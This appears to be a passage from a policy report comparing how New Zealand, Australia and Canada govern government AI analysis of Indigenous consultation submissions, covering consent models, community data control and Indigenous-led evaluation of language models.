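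A spokesperson for Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible for digitising government, said he would consider the recommendations "in due course" and the government would table its response in Parliament, according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI*. The general election came soon afterwards, in November 2026, and the government does not appear to have responded yet. During the campaign, the Labour Party promised an AI office and "clear expectations" for the public service, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

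### Australia

Australia, unlike New Zealand, has a government-wide policy on Indigenous data. The Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data, released in 2024, asks federal agencies to partner with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on data about them, build the skills to do so, tell communities what data the agencies hold, and make their data systems more inclusive. It builds on the Maiam nayri Wingara collective's definition of Indigenous data, which would cover a land council's submission. But its title refers to governance rather than sovereignty, and agencies keep the final decision.

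A separate, mandatory policy on AI in government requires each agency to name an accountable official and publish a statement about its use of AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, adds impact assessments for some uses, and agencies are phasing these in. In 2024 the government trialled an assessment form in which it asked agencies to describe how any system using Indigenous data was consistent with the 2024 framework on Indigenous data. An official would have to answer that question before running the software.

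The National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA) leads federal policy for Indigenous people, but its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, dated February 2025, doesn't mention the framework or Indigenous data. It reports that staff have had Copilot for workplace productivity since September 2024, and that the agency has not authorised any AI that could significantly affect the public without a person involved. NIAA gets its computer network from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whose AI policy takes precedence over NIAA's if they conflict. The statement doesn't make clear whether staff may put an Aboriginal organisation's submission into Copilot.

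Consent plays little part in the current rules. Australia's Privacy Act generally requires consent before an agency collects sensitive information such as someone's ethnic origin or political opinions, but officials can usually infer that someone consented because they sent a submission. Officials went beyond this requirement in the consultation on high-risk AI by letting people opt out of AI analysis.

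### Canada

Canada's strictest AI rule mostly doesn't apply to consultations. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa. It must also give notice and involve people in the process according to the level of risk. Sorting the answers to the AI strategy consultation didn't decide anything about any respondent, so the directive's main protections don't apply. Federal guidance on generative AI covers more uses and advises officials to be open about them, but departments can decide how to follow it.

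The federal Privacy Act also protects individuals, and it lets a department use their personal information, without asking them again, for the purpose it was collected for. The Access to Information Act does protect information that certain Indigenous governments give Ottawa in confidence, but the governments it lists are largely those with modern treaties or self-government agreements. Band councils under the Indian Act govern most First Nations, and a council that isn't listed can't count on this protection when someone requests its submission.

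No federal law makes OCAP binding on officials. A 2021 statute commits the government to aligning federal law with the UN Declaration, and the action plan under it includes support for Indigenous data sovereignty through legislation, regulation or policy. The regulations the Assembly of First Nations has asked for would be one way to provide that support.

Canada already has rules of this kind for researchers. The federal research funding agencies' ethics policy requires a university team whose work is likely to affect the welfare of a First Nation, Inuit or Métis community to engage with that community and agree with it on how to do so. An ethics board would ask about this if a professor coded 60 First Nations' submissions to study their views on mining, but a department that coded the same submissions to brief its minister would not be asked.

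### The three countries compared

The table describes a national ministry that uses AI on submissions to a routine consultation. "Required" means that a law or mandatory government-wide policy demands the step, "advised" means that only guidance recommends it, and "absent" means that neither applies. The duty to consult applies separately, whatever software officials use.

| | New Zealand | Australia | Canada |
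|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that officials use AI | Advised | Required as one statement per agency, not for each consultation | Advised |
| Individual consent to AI processing | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Collective consent | Absent | Absent, though the 2024 framework advises partnership | Absent |
| Impact assessment | Advised | Required for projects with high privacy risks and, increasingly, some AI uses | Required for administrative decisions, which leaves out most consultations |
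| Indigenous oversight | Absent, though some ministries tell staff to consult Treaty partners | Advised | Absent |

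## Whose consent should be needed, and who should run the analysis?

In New Zealand, Australia and Canada, no general law or binding policy requires officials to ask permission before they put a submission through a language model. Some people think that is right. Others want officials to give notice and read the texts themselves, to agree on the method with the Indigenous nation concerned, or to leave the analysis to that nation. They disagree partly about whether permission should come from an individual or a whole people.

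### Individual and collective consent

Individual consent is one person's agreement to what happens to her own information. Collective consent is a group's agreement, given through its own institutions, to what happens to information that concerns the group. The two can conflict when an elder wants a ministry to publish her account of a burial ground but her hapū wants to keep it private, or when an iwi's board approves a use of members' submissions that some members dislike.

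*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023), which Māori data experts wrote for the whole public service, makes the fullest argument for collective consent in New Zealand. Whakapapa describes a person's relatives as well as the person, so one relative's agreement can expose all the others. Officials can also combine many people's records into a claim about a group and act on it without naming anyone. Deleting names does little to prevent this, and a group as small as a hapū may be easy to recognise anyway. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, calls the idea that an individual can own data "a very Pākehā one" (Pākehā are European New Zealanders), because many people share a family's or tribe's knowledge.

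Kukutai and colleagues therefore want free, prior and informed consent to govern how agencies collect, use and share Māori data. This is stricter than the Privacy Act, which generally lets an agency collect personal information that it needs for a lawful purpose. They think an agency that collects new Māori data should have the explicit support of at least one collective with rights in it, but they don't require every Māori body to agree. Where consent isn't possible, they ask for openness and strong controls on later use.

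Submissions are unusual because the sender starts the exchange. When an iwi's board signs a submission, the collective has already agreed that officials may read it, so any further consent concerns other uses. A one-line message from an individual contains little information about anyone else. Collective consent matters most when an individual's submission contains knowledge a group holds in common, and when officials want to reuse what they have received.

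### One process for everyone

The case for a single process is that a consultation asks the public for its views and should treat everyone who answers alike. People choose to write because they want to influence officials. If officials apply one procedure, nobody has to prove their ancestry, no ministry decides who counts as Indigenous, and no outside body gains a veto over how the government processes submissions. Equal treatment also protects minorities from officials who might separate their submissions and ignore them. David Seymour's ACT Party defended the Treaty Principles Bill as giving everyone equal rights before the law. Supporters of equal treatment can also cite the Treaty's third article, which promises Māori the rights of British subjects.

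Herenga ā Nuku, the public agency that looks after New Zealanders' access to the outdoors, takes a similar approach in its *Terms of use*. Anything people send through its website, including submissions, is non-confidential, except for certain personal information. Senders keep their copyright but give the agency an irrevocable licence to publish the material in any form and let others reuse it. This helps open debate, since anyone can quote what a lobby group told the agency. But it would be a poor fit for an elder who described a burial ground in a submission about a walking track, because she couldn't withdraw her permission.

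Officials already treat submissions differently. Britain's water review had experts individually read long responses from companies and regulators, and New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation had staff read every submission from an organisation. If a water company's response deserves separate reading because it is long and technical, equal treatment is no reason to refuse an iwi the same. Equality is a stronger argument against giving some people's opinions extra weight than against taking extra care to understand them. The argument works best for short messages from individuals, who all need an accurate count and ordinary privacy.

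### Notice and human reading

A government can also use AI without asking permission, provided it tells people beforehand and staff still read the submissions. Supporters can argue that ministries have never asked submitters to approve databases or search software, and that consent forms often protect people poorly, as the Havasupai found after signing one. Having a person read the text protects every submitter, and officials don't need to work out who may speak for a group.

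Nelson City Council came close to this standard with its consultation on a long-term plan. Staff and councillors read all 1,505 submissions. According to RNZ, staff removed personal data before a local firm's AI tool counted views for and against and summarised them, and staff revised the resulting draft report several times. At five minutes per submission, the reading would take one person about 125 hours, or three weeks of work. The AI saved time mainly on counting and drafting.

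At the same rate, reading the 22,821 submissions on the Regulatory Standards Bill would take four people about 12 weeks, or 1,900 hours in total. A ministry might find that hard to arrange but could afford it. With 300,000 submissions, people could probably read only every collective submission and a sample of the others.

If a government only gives notice that AI will process submissions, people who object must either accept it or not make a submission, and an iwi that doesn't make one may lose its chance to affect the policy. Removing personal data also leaves in details that only a local person would recognise as sensitive, such as the name of a spring. Staff who read the submission afterwards might notice these details, but the AI supplier would already have them.

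### A joint decision by the treaty partners

Supporters of a joint decision argue that the Crown should not choose a language model and a list of labels alone, because those choices determine how its treaty partner's submissions are presented to ministers. Before a consultation opened, officials and iwi would agree on whether to use AI at all, which labels it would apply, where it would run and who would check it.

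Kukutai and colleagues describe the relationship between the government and Māori as a *waka hourua*, a double-hulled canoe in which each has a hull and both share the decisions. They write that the government's hull currently holds far more money and data. Their report followed workshops in 2020 where iwi leaders, Māori data experts and senior officials from 16 agencies discussed what should change. Māori wanted far more than voluntary principles, and there was "no appetite for yet more advisory committees". The options include a Chief Māori Data Steward with powers equal to those of the existing Government Chief Data Steward, audits, and bans on sending some kinds of Māori data overseas.

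Te Kāhui Raraunga, which published the report for a group of iwi leaders, has since extended it to AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the organisation's framework calls for an independent monitoring body, a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, and the ability to leave or change a system that proves biased. Kirikowhai Mikaere, its lead technician, said people had provided data without really giving permission for anyone to use it in AI.

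The common objection that consent would let one group block the government is much weaker for AI processing than for a mine. Refusing consent to a mine ends the project, but if an iwi refuses AI processing, staff read its submission themselves, as they did until a few years ago, and the policy carries on. The objection becomes serious again if iwi also want to decide how officials process everyone else's submissions, because a farmer could reasonably ask why an iwi should choose the software that sorts his letter. Iwi have a better claim to a say over labels that describe Māori positions, even when officials apply those labels to all submissions.

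New Zealand has some experience of working this way. The data governance report came out of an agreement between iwi leaders and Stats NZ, the national statistics office. Scoop's *Release Of Te Kāhui Raraunga/Data Iwi Leaders Group Māori Data Governance Model* reports that Stats NZ welcomed it as a robust challenge to the current data system, but that the government had not considered any specific proposals. Individual agencies have gone further. Te Papa's *AI Governance Policy* (2025) recognises the report as a model for the national museum's work, and the foreign ministry (MFAT) set up a governance group in its *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024). For agencies sharing information with other parties, dns.govt.nz's *Māori data* passes on advice to talk to their Māori advisers early and record where the data came from and why someone collected it.

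The government also gives companies advice that its own ministries don't have to follow. *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, on data.govt.nz, advises firms to involve Māori early, seek informed consent, protect collective information and avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission. The advice isn't binding on firms either, but a ministry that thinks these steps are reasonable for a shop or a software company would struggle to call them impractical for 114 submissions from iwi and hapū.

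### Community-held data and community analysis

People who want communities to hold the data point out that a joint agreement still leaves the text on a ministry's server. A new government can drop the agreement, and the iwi may not find out what happens to the text afterwards. If the iwi holds the text, officials have to ask permission for each new use. Community analysts are also more likely to know a submission's dialect and the places and history it refers to.

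Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that objected to OpenAI's use of Māori speech, has worked out the most detailed terms. It belongs to five iwi in New Zealand's far north. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, which the broadcaster published under its full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, explains its approach. It regards itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner, so it uses a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence. Anyone who wants the data has to ask, staff decide by Māori custom, and any benefit has to go back to the people the data came from. It does not release its Māori data openly because it expects companies with more money would profit from it before Māori could.

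Other versions of the licence cover Te Hiku's tools. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which governs its language-processing service, users remain the guardians of whatever they send for processing and decide separately whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription tool and forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku also prohibits using its tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking.

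The rule about processing would transfer easily to submissions. A ministry could write into its contract with an AI supplier that the iwi remains the guardian of its text, and that the supplier needs the iwi's separate permission to train on it. The ministry would give up almost nothing and could keep its copy. Under Herenga ā Nuku's terms, by contrast, the sender gives the agency a permanent right to republish.

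A licence binds only the people who accept it, and a company that copies text from a website may never see the terms. According to B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*, the news site Newsroom reported in 2024 that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's language database. Te Hiku Media describes itself in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) as a small team that cannot respond to every request.

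Others have adapted the idea. Taiuru has proposed five more licences that build on Te Hiku's and on traditional Māori law about guardianship and rank. According to digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a government lab has Te Hiku's permission to use its licence as the default for Māori knowledge that people develop with the lab. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* lets Māori communities set the terms on which the council may use maps and cultural knowledge. An iwi could attach a similar agreement to a submission, but the ministry would have to accept it.

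Some communities are building their own data storage. In 2026, Te Kāhui Raraunga launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network that runs independently of government. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that the network encrypts what it stores and that only the Māori who submit data hold the keys. An ordinary language model cannot make sense of encrypted text, so the keyholder effectively decides whether each analysis goes ahead. Encryption protects an iwi's archive and drafts, but not the readable copy it sends to a minister.

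Kukutai and colleagues favour repatriating data that agencies already hold. The agency would return the data to Māori and delete its own copies, with exceptions that Māori agree to, such as disaster recovery. Officials who needed the data later could ask for temporary access. Kukutai and colleagues allow for official records that the state must keep. They also note that the law lets a minister approve an iwi's or hapū's own archive to hold public records, so old submissions could lawfully be stored outside government.

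Canada is putting more money into institutions of this kind. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which promotes OCAP, received C$73 million from the federal government to develop a national data strategy. Its plan is built around semi-autonomous regional centres, staffed organisations meant to serve the information needs that First Nations define for themselves. A regional centre could conceivably hold a nation's submissions, run a model on its own computers and send the ministry coded results, with the original text available on request.

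Victoria's Yoorrook Justice Commission, which had the powers of a royal commission, investigated injustices against First Peoples in the state until it finished in 2025. People who gave evidence could choose whether to make it public, withhold their names or keep it confidential. Because the government would inherit the commission's records, the state's Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that sensitive evidence could remain closed after the commission ended. A ministry could offer the same choices on a consultation form, but it would have to use confidential evidence carefully because a minister who relies on it cannot fully explain the decision to everyone else.

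Community analysis raises a problem that community storage does not, because an iwi that analyses its own submission is also arguing a case. A minister needs someone independent to check the result, as they would if property developers summarised their own submissions. Officials should receive both the iwi's summary and the original argument, and say where they read the argument differently. They have less need to see the exact location of a grave, as long as someone they trust can confirm that it lies in the path of a proposed road.

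### What Indigenous people say they want

There is little direct evidence about what Indigenous people want from AI in consultations. The Relational Futures project in Australia asked more generally how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people encounter AI. According to The Living Library's *Relational Futures*, 36 people answered an online survey and 22 took part in yarning circles, a traditional Indigenous form of group conversation. With so few participants, the initial findings can show what some people think and why, but not how common those views are.

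*‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports that participants had limited trust in AI and that many were willing to refuse it. They worried that automated decisions would be harder to see and question, especially in welfare and health services. But one participant's biggest concern was that Indigenous people would be left behind if they were not involved in designing AI. *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026) reports that participants used AI a lot but had mixed confidence in it.

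The researchers also showed participants an imaginary "AI Elder" that could advise people on culture. Participants asked whom it would speak for and answer to. Elders have authority because their community knows them and can hold them responsible, which is not true of software. One participant said that "cultural authority must always sit with mob, not technology" ("mob" is a common word for one's own people). A summary of an iwi's position, however fluent, could meet the same objection if nobody from the iwi had checked it.

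Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people, along with consent and community governance of data in all AI systems. It also recommends protecting cultural knowledge from unauthorised use. These recommendations fit both a joint decision and community control, so they don't settle which is better.

Tukaki reports, without figures, that many Māori are more concerned than the wider population about government data sharing and integrated databases. Kukutai and colleagues cite surveys in which Māori trust institutions such as Parliament and the police less than other ethnic groups do. Lower trust is a reason to offer Māori more control, but it doesn't show that most would want their iwi to approve the processing of their own letters. The 2020 workshops are better evidence of what Māori leaders and data specialists want than of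 what the woman who writes "I oppose this bill" would choose. A ministry could find out by adding the question to its next consultation form.

### The same submissions, read for racism

A Māori-led research team is applying language models to the 300,000 submissions on the Treaty Principles Bill, according to Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, New Zealand's Māori research centre. Waikaremoana Waitoki, a clinical psychologist at the University of Waikato, leads the project, which aims to identify how racism operates in the discussion of Māori and Te Tiriti.

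The team will use language models to find recurring themes, then draw on theories of racism to examine faulty reasoning in the submissions. It will also collect stories that counter racist rhetoric. It plans to share the results with communities, academics and officials at *wānanga* (meetings for learning and discussion) and in creative work, and to publish a toolkit to help the public recognise racism. The project description criticises the select committee for missing opportunities to centre Māori aspirations in its own analysis.

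The committee and the researchers have the same submissions and may use similar software, but for different purposes. Officials want to know how many people support a bill and why, while Waitoki's team wants to know what the arguments assume about Māori. So Māori objections to official AI analysis are often about who chooses the questions, who interprets the answers and who benefits, and not necessarily about running submissions through a model.

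The project also raises the question of consent for people who wrote in support of the bill. They probably didn't expect a university team to examine their submissions for racism, and might resent it. Requiring every author's consent would stop this research, as it would the outside analyses of Canada's AI consultation. It would also stop a critic of iwi from analysing their published submissions. Fair rules would require all researchers to quote people accurately, publish their methods, and avoid treating a model's label as proof that a particular person is racist.

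### Who speaks for a people?

Iwi boards, hapū, marae, urban Māori organisations and national bodies all represent Māori in some way, so an agency seeking a joint decision may have several possible partners. Brown and colleagues want Māori authority to operate at the appropriate scale, which could be an iwi, a hapū or another collective. Kukutai and colleagues ask agencies to adopt a clear and open process for working out who has rights in a set of data.

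Membership is also hard to establish. Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika reports that 84% of its iwi members live outside the far north. An iwi's office may have little contact with some of them. The 2018 census missed more than 30% of the Māori population, and its data on iwi affiliation was too poor for many uses. A ministry that wanted to consult each Māori submitter's iwi would often have to guess which iwi that was.

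For most collective submissions, the body that signed the text can decide how it is used. A national Māori organisation could negotiate standard terms, such as a ban on training, but shouldn't be able to waive them for an iwi that wants to keep them. Consent is harder to settle when a submission contains another group's knowledge. If an iwi's submission describes a spring that two of its hapū use, officials should ask whether the hapū agreed. If the hapū disagree about disclosure, the cautious course is to leave the location out of the model and the published summary until they settle it, because officials can't withdraw a location once it is public.

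### Individuals and dissenters

Suppose a woman wants to tell a minister that her iwi's board is wrong to support a mine. If officials sent all submissions from iwi members to the iwi for analysis, the people she criticises would read her words before the minister did, and she might decide not to write. This would be a worse failure than an inaccurate label, and it would harm people who already have little power in their own community.

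New Zealand has a precedent for the deterrent effect, although it involved a ministry rather than an iwi. In 2016 the Ministry of Social Development began requiring charities, including some that dealt with family violence, to hand over information about individual clients in return for funding. Kukutai and colleagues recount how the Privacy Commissioner found that people who needed help might stay away or give false details. The ministry dropped the requirement. People who distrust an iwi office could react the same way.

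The UN Declaration recognises the rights of Indigenous individuals as well as peoples, and Canada's courts let each residential school survivor decide about his or her own file. Collective consent can be compatible with these individual rights if it only adds protection against outside use. An iwi could stop a supplier from training a model on its members' submissions, but not stop a member from reaching the minister. If a dissenter's letter reveals restricted knowledge, officials can hold back that passage and process the rest.

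Community analysis would need a similar limit. An iwi could analyse its own submission and the letters of members who chose that route, while the ministry analysed all other letters. Otherwise, an iwi could leave out its members' objections, and the consultation could report unanimous support.

### Finding the submissions without guessing at ethnicity

Opponents of special handling argue that officials would have to decide who is Indigenous, and that a model might infer this from surnames, addresses or writing style. This is a real danger, because a list of people whom software had identified as Māori, with their political opinions, would be the kind of government profiling that makes many Māori wary.

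Whether such a list is needed depends on what triggers the handling. An organisation can declare on a form that it is an iwi, hapū or First Nation, as people could in the Regulatory Standards Bill consultation. For emails, a keyword search checked by staff can identify organisations without considering individuals' ancestry. Protecting restricted knowledge doesn't require labelling submitters by ethnicity either, because a burial ground needs the same protection whether an elder or a non-Māori archaeologist mentions it.

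A ministry could ask individuals, as a voluntary question, whether they want to be counted in a figure for Māori submitters. If it doesn't ask, it should not publish such a figure. A group's views are harder to see when nobody counts them, but asking people and accepting an incomplete count is still better than having a model guess who is Māori.

Searching for sensitive passages may itself involve software, but a basic keyword search on the ministry's own computers sends no text to anyone else. That search will miss some passages, so the form should also let submitters mark parts they don't want an outside company to process.

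### Cost and delay

Getting consent for collective submissions and handling them separately would take less work than people might expect. The Ministry for Regulation identified 221 submissions from iwi, hapū and Māori organisations. If a specialist spent two hours reading, summarising and checking each one with the sender, the total would be 442 hours, or under three weeks' work for four people. Asking all 22,821 submitters for permission through a question on the form would take each of them a few seconds and would be far more practical than writing to them individually.

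Delay depends mostly on when officials contact iwi. If they wait until submissions close, any disagreement about AI will hold up advice to ministers. Agreeing on a method before the consultation opens avoids this, and a standing agreement covering all of a ministry's consultations would save even more time. Waiting can also hurt iwi, for example when they are asking the government to close an overfished bay quickly.

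Special handling could also become a slow lane, unless officials hold the other results back until they have read the iwi submissions.

Much of the burden would fall on the communities. Kukutai and colleagues write that Māori experts are already stretched and that many iwi and hapū can't afford the staff and equipment to use their own data fully. A right to approve every ministry's use of AI could therefore mean unpaid work for the same few people, and ministries might treat silence as agreement. The government would need to pay for their time, and if nobody answers, people should read the submission without an outside model.

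Running the analysis costs more than approving it. New Zealand's official classification lists more than 100 iwi and related groups, and it would be wasteful for each to buy its own system when they could share one. Te Kāhui Raraunga already runs Te Whata, a website where iwi can see and adapt statistics about their own people. Iwi used it during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign to decide which streets to visit. A shared service for submissions would still need staff who could judge the output, and they are harder to find than computers.

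### Capture and breach

Community bodies can misuse data too. A faction might control the board, or staff might use a list of submitters to find out who disagrees with them. In 2024 people who had worked at an Auckland marae alleged that personal information collected there for the census and a vaccination campaign had been used to help a political party. The marae and the party denied this. An inquiry for the Public Service Commission reported in February 2025 that government agencies had lacked adequate safeguards when they shared information with outside providers, but it did not decide whether anyone had misused the information. The inquiry shows that transferring data without clear rules can make it impossible to prove how the data was used.

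The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for a long time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies her findings to data and AI. In these systems, it was clear who belonged, and most people affected by the rules could help to change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence, and members had an easy way to settle disputes. An iwi's data body could adopt all of these practices. Te Tira Whakamātaki's *A Māori Data Sovereignty Framework* makes a council of leaders accountable for data and provides consent forms and sharing agreements. Councils also need oversight, so members should be able to complain to an outsider. It is unclear whether rules that worked for fisheries would work as well for data, because copying a file is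 harder to detect than overfishing a bay.

It is less clear whether local or central storage is more secure. Small organisations have fewer specialists, but a central government store gives an attacker far more from one break-in. Kukutai and colleagues favour many connected local systems partly for this reason, though someone would have to maintain each one. Large public bodies also have security failures. In 2021, attackers disabled the systems of Waikato's health board and released patients' information. Communities and ministries should therefore have to meet the same security standard before they hold sensitive submissions.

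### Consent at each stage

People arguing about "using AI on submissions" often treat several acts as one. The table shows the permission each position implies at each stage for a submission from an iwi or First Nation.

| Stage | One process for everyone | Notice and human reading | Joint decision | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials read the text | Sending it is enough | Sending it is enough | Sending it is enough | The community chooses which parts to send |
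| Officials label who sent it | None | None, but a person checks | The nation helps write the categories and identifies itself | The community supplies the label |
| A model translates it | None | Notice, and a fluent person checks | The nation agrees the method | The community translates it or chooses the translator |
| A ministry sends it to an outside model | None beyond privacy law | Notice in advance | The nation's agreement | The community's agreement, preferably with a model it runs |
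| The ministry keeps it | None, under records law | Notice of how long and why | Agreed rules for access and reuse | The community holds the main copy, and the state keeps only what the law requires |
| Someone trains a model on it | The same rule for all submitters | Separate notice at least | The nation's separate agreement | The community's separate agreement, or a ban |
| The ministry publishes a summary | None | A person checks it | The nation can correct its part | The community writes or approves its part |

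The positions are furthest apart on sending the text to an outside model. Supporters of notice see this as an ordinary contract for office software, while supporters of joint decisions see a transfer to a company the nation never chose. Storing the text in New Zealand doesn't resolve the matter, because under the US CLOUD Act, American investigators can require technology companies based in the United States to hand over data they hold on foreign servers. This hardly matters for a public argument about water law, which the iwi may already have posted online, but it matters a good deal for a restricted appendix. A ministry can treat the two differently without settling the general disagreement.

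Labelling deserves more attention than it gets. Nobody thinks an iwi must consent before an official writes "iwi" in a spreadsheet. But correcting a wrong label discloses nothing new, and even someone who wants one process for everyone has no reason to stop submitters from seeing how officials have classified them. The same goes for summaries, as long as officials can still add why they disagree.

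Community control over whether submissions are kept can conflict with the state's duty to everyone to keep public records. If officials return an iwi's submission and delete their copy, a later court or parliamentary inquiry may be unable to find out what the minister knew. The iwi may also need that record to prove that officials ignored it. The more workable arrangement is for the ministry to keep a sealed official copy and for the iwi to decide about new uses, with the law setting out when a judge or archivist may open the copy.

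Agreement looks easiest on whether suppliers may train AI on submissions. Those who want a single process can support a rule that no supplier may train on anyone's submission without asking, since it treats all submitters alike. Ministries already ask suppliers to promise this, but the promises don't bind companies that copy submissions from Parliament's website. Only legislation or restricted publication could deal with that copying.

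## How could communities test the models themselves?

In a community-controlled evaluation, the community affected by an AI system sets the criteria, holds the test material and decides how to act on the result. So far, officials have made those decisions themselves. The documents that the Ministry for Regulation released show no role for iwi in its checks on the Regulatory Standards Bill submissions.

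Those checks compared the model's labels with the officials' own reading, so they could not catch a mistake that both made, even with a larger sample. An iwi reviewing the same labels would compare them with what it had meant to say. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of standard tests for language models, concludes that a test score is not a valid guide to using a model in a setting the test was not designed for. It recommends that affected communities help define the criteria.

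Taking part in a test can still fall well short of controlling it. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in India in which community members' feedback shaped which health questions a chatbot test covered, how the researchers built the test and how they scored the answers. An iwi with control could also keep the test questions to itself and stop a ministry from using a model that failed the test.

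### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

*Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) extends the six Māori data sovereignty principles to algorithms. It defines an algorithm broadly, as the whole process by which people, data and software reach a decision. In a consultation, that would include the ministry's reasons for using a model, its list of labels and the briefing to the minister. The extended principles include a right for Māori to challenge an output, and free, prior and informed consent from any Māori community on which an algorithm is used.

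The assessment has three steps. Assessors first measure whether the system produces worse outcomes for Māori, and by how much. They then use the principles to write questions about each component of the system, looking for what the paper calls colonising bias, meaning injustice that stems from colonisation and harms an Indigenous group. Once the problems they find are fixed, assessors measure again. A University of Waikato webinar in April 2024 added that they should repeat the cycle if necessary.

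This method would suit the "unclear" labels given to submissions on the Regulatory Standards Bill. The first step would be to measure the gap between the share of iwi and hapū submissions labelled "unclear" and the share of individual submissions. Asking about the design would then show that there was no label for submitters who objected only to parts of the bill. The ministry could add that label, run the submissions again and see whether the gap closed.

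The paper is less clear about who the assessors should be. It calls for the questioning to be done in a Māori way, but it also presents the principles as useful to non-Māori developers and acknowledges that they may not increase Māori participation. A ministry could therefore work through the questions on its own and report that it had applied the framework. The paper also doesn't explain how to measure bias, which would be the hard part for a set of 114 long submissions. It describes trying a more fixed list of questions, which worked well for some algorithms and much less easily for others, and so favours writing new questions each time. New questions fit each system better but make it harder to compare ministries.

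Two later works take the idea further. *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* (O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives practical advice on applying Māori principles to the design and running of such systems. In *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems* (2025), Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie report assessing some algorithms that New Zealand agencies were already using. Their conference abstract doesn't name the algorithms or give the findings, so it shows that someone has used the framework but not how well it works.

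### Taiuru's framework

In the presentation *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, Karaitiana Taiuru (2025) listed Māori algorithmic sovereignty among models that don't work outside academic publications, because researchers often lead them and they lack accountability to communities. Taiuru added that iwi and Māori organisations create their own models.

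In March 2026 Taiuru released a framework called He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi, roughly "a person, a puppet, a shadow". Under the framework, according to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), Māori organisations, iwi and communities assess whether an AI system respects tikanga, how it collects, stores and uses information, and whether Māori keep authority over knowledge that came from them. Waatea News reports no use of the framework and no results. It says it used AI to write the article, so the summary may have lost some of Taiuru's detail.

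These criteria help a community decide whether to accept a system at all. An iwi could use them to reject a supplier that keeps copies of submissions, but not to measure how often the model misreads a claim to a river. The same is true of the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead's five tikanga tests, an older approach that Taiuru recommends for deciding whether data is tapu. Munn's *The five tests* applies them to AI. The tests help Māori reach a position on a contentious question, which an iwi might do before it measures errors.

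### The Hawaiian language assessment

The most detailed account of Indigenous staff judging a language model's work comes from the Kaiapuni Assessment of Educational Outcomes (KĀʿEO), which tests pupils in Hawaiʻi whose schools teach entirely in Hawaiian. Its questions are written only in Hawaiian, which most of the analysts who study which questions perform badly can't read.

Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann (2025), in *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI*, describe a trial that October. Google's NotebookLM analysed 58 questions that had performed badly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the analysis into six plain briefs for the question writers. One reviewer checked each brief against the statistics, and another, from the KĀʿEO team, checked that it was faithful to Hawaiian language and culture. No brief reached the question writers without the KĀʿEO team's approval. The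 programme's AI policy sets out seven values, including protection of the language, stewardship of pupils' data and the priority of human expertise over efficiency.

All six briefs passed without fundamental revision. But the KĀʿEO reviewers noticed that the AI had treated some Hawaiian constructions as mistakes. They might be mistakes in English, but Hawaiian speakers value them as signs of skill. The team left the AI's advice on these constructions out of its training sessions. The AI did better with structural faults, such as questions that packed several calculations into one answer. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann conclude that people should remain responsible for cultural and linguistic interpretation.

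Those models are now old, and newer ones may read Hawaiian grammar better. The team was also assessing its own workflow and did not measure how often the reviewers agreed. Still, the trial shows a weakness in scoring whole documents. A report that all six briefs had passed would hide a misreading serious enough to mislead teachers. An iwi testing a model on submissions would learn more by counting each kind of error separately.

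### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

No Indigenous community appears to have published its own test of a language model on consultation submissions. In the closest examples, Indigenous people wrote the criteria or judged the output, but rarely did both.

In Australia, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025), in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for lesson material on Indigenous topics. They judged the answers by two guides that Indigenous authors had written or helped to write, with criteria such as who made a resource and whether it credits the holders of the knowledge. Both tools failed consistently. Copilot made up phrases in an Indigenous language without being asked to, and ChatGPT listed documentaries that don't exist and suggested ways to find them. But the university researchers chose the requests and did the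 judging. They also tested the tools on writing new material, which gives a model more room to invent things than summarising a submission does.

The IKTRACE project on Arctic documents had a similar division of work between Inuit partners and outside experts. Azin and colleagues had three of the experts review 105 passages that the software had matched to a category and rate their accuracy and usefulness to communities. At Six Nations Polytechnic, an Indigenous-run college in Ontario, staff created an assessment tool with questions such as whose knowledge a work puts at its centre. But according to the college's *Authentic Research*, they use it to select research about AI and language learning, not to score what a model writes.

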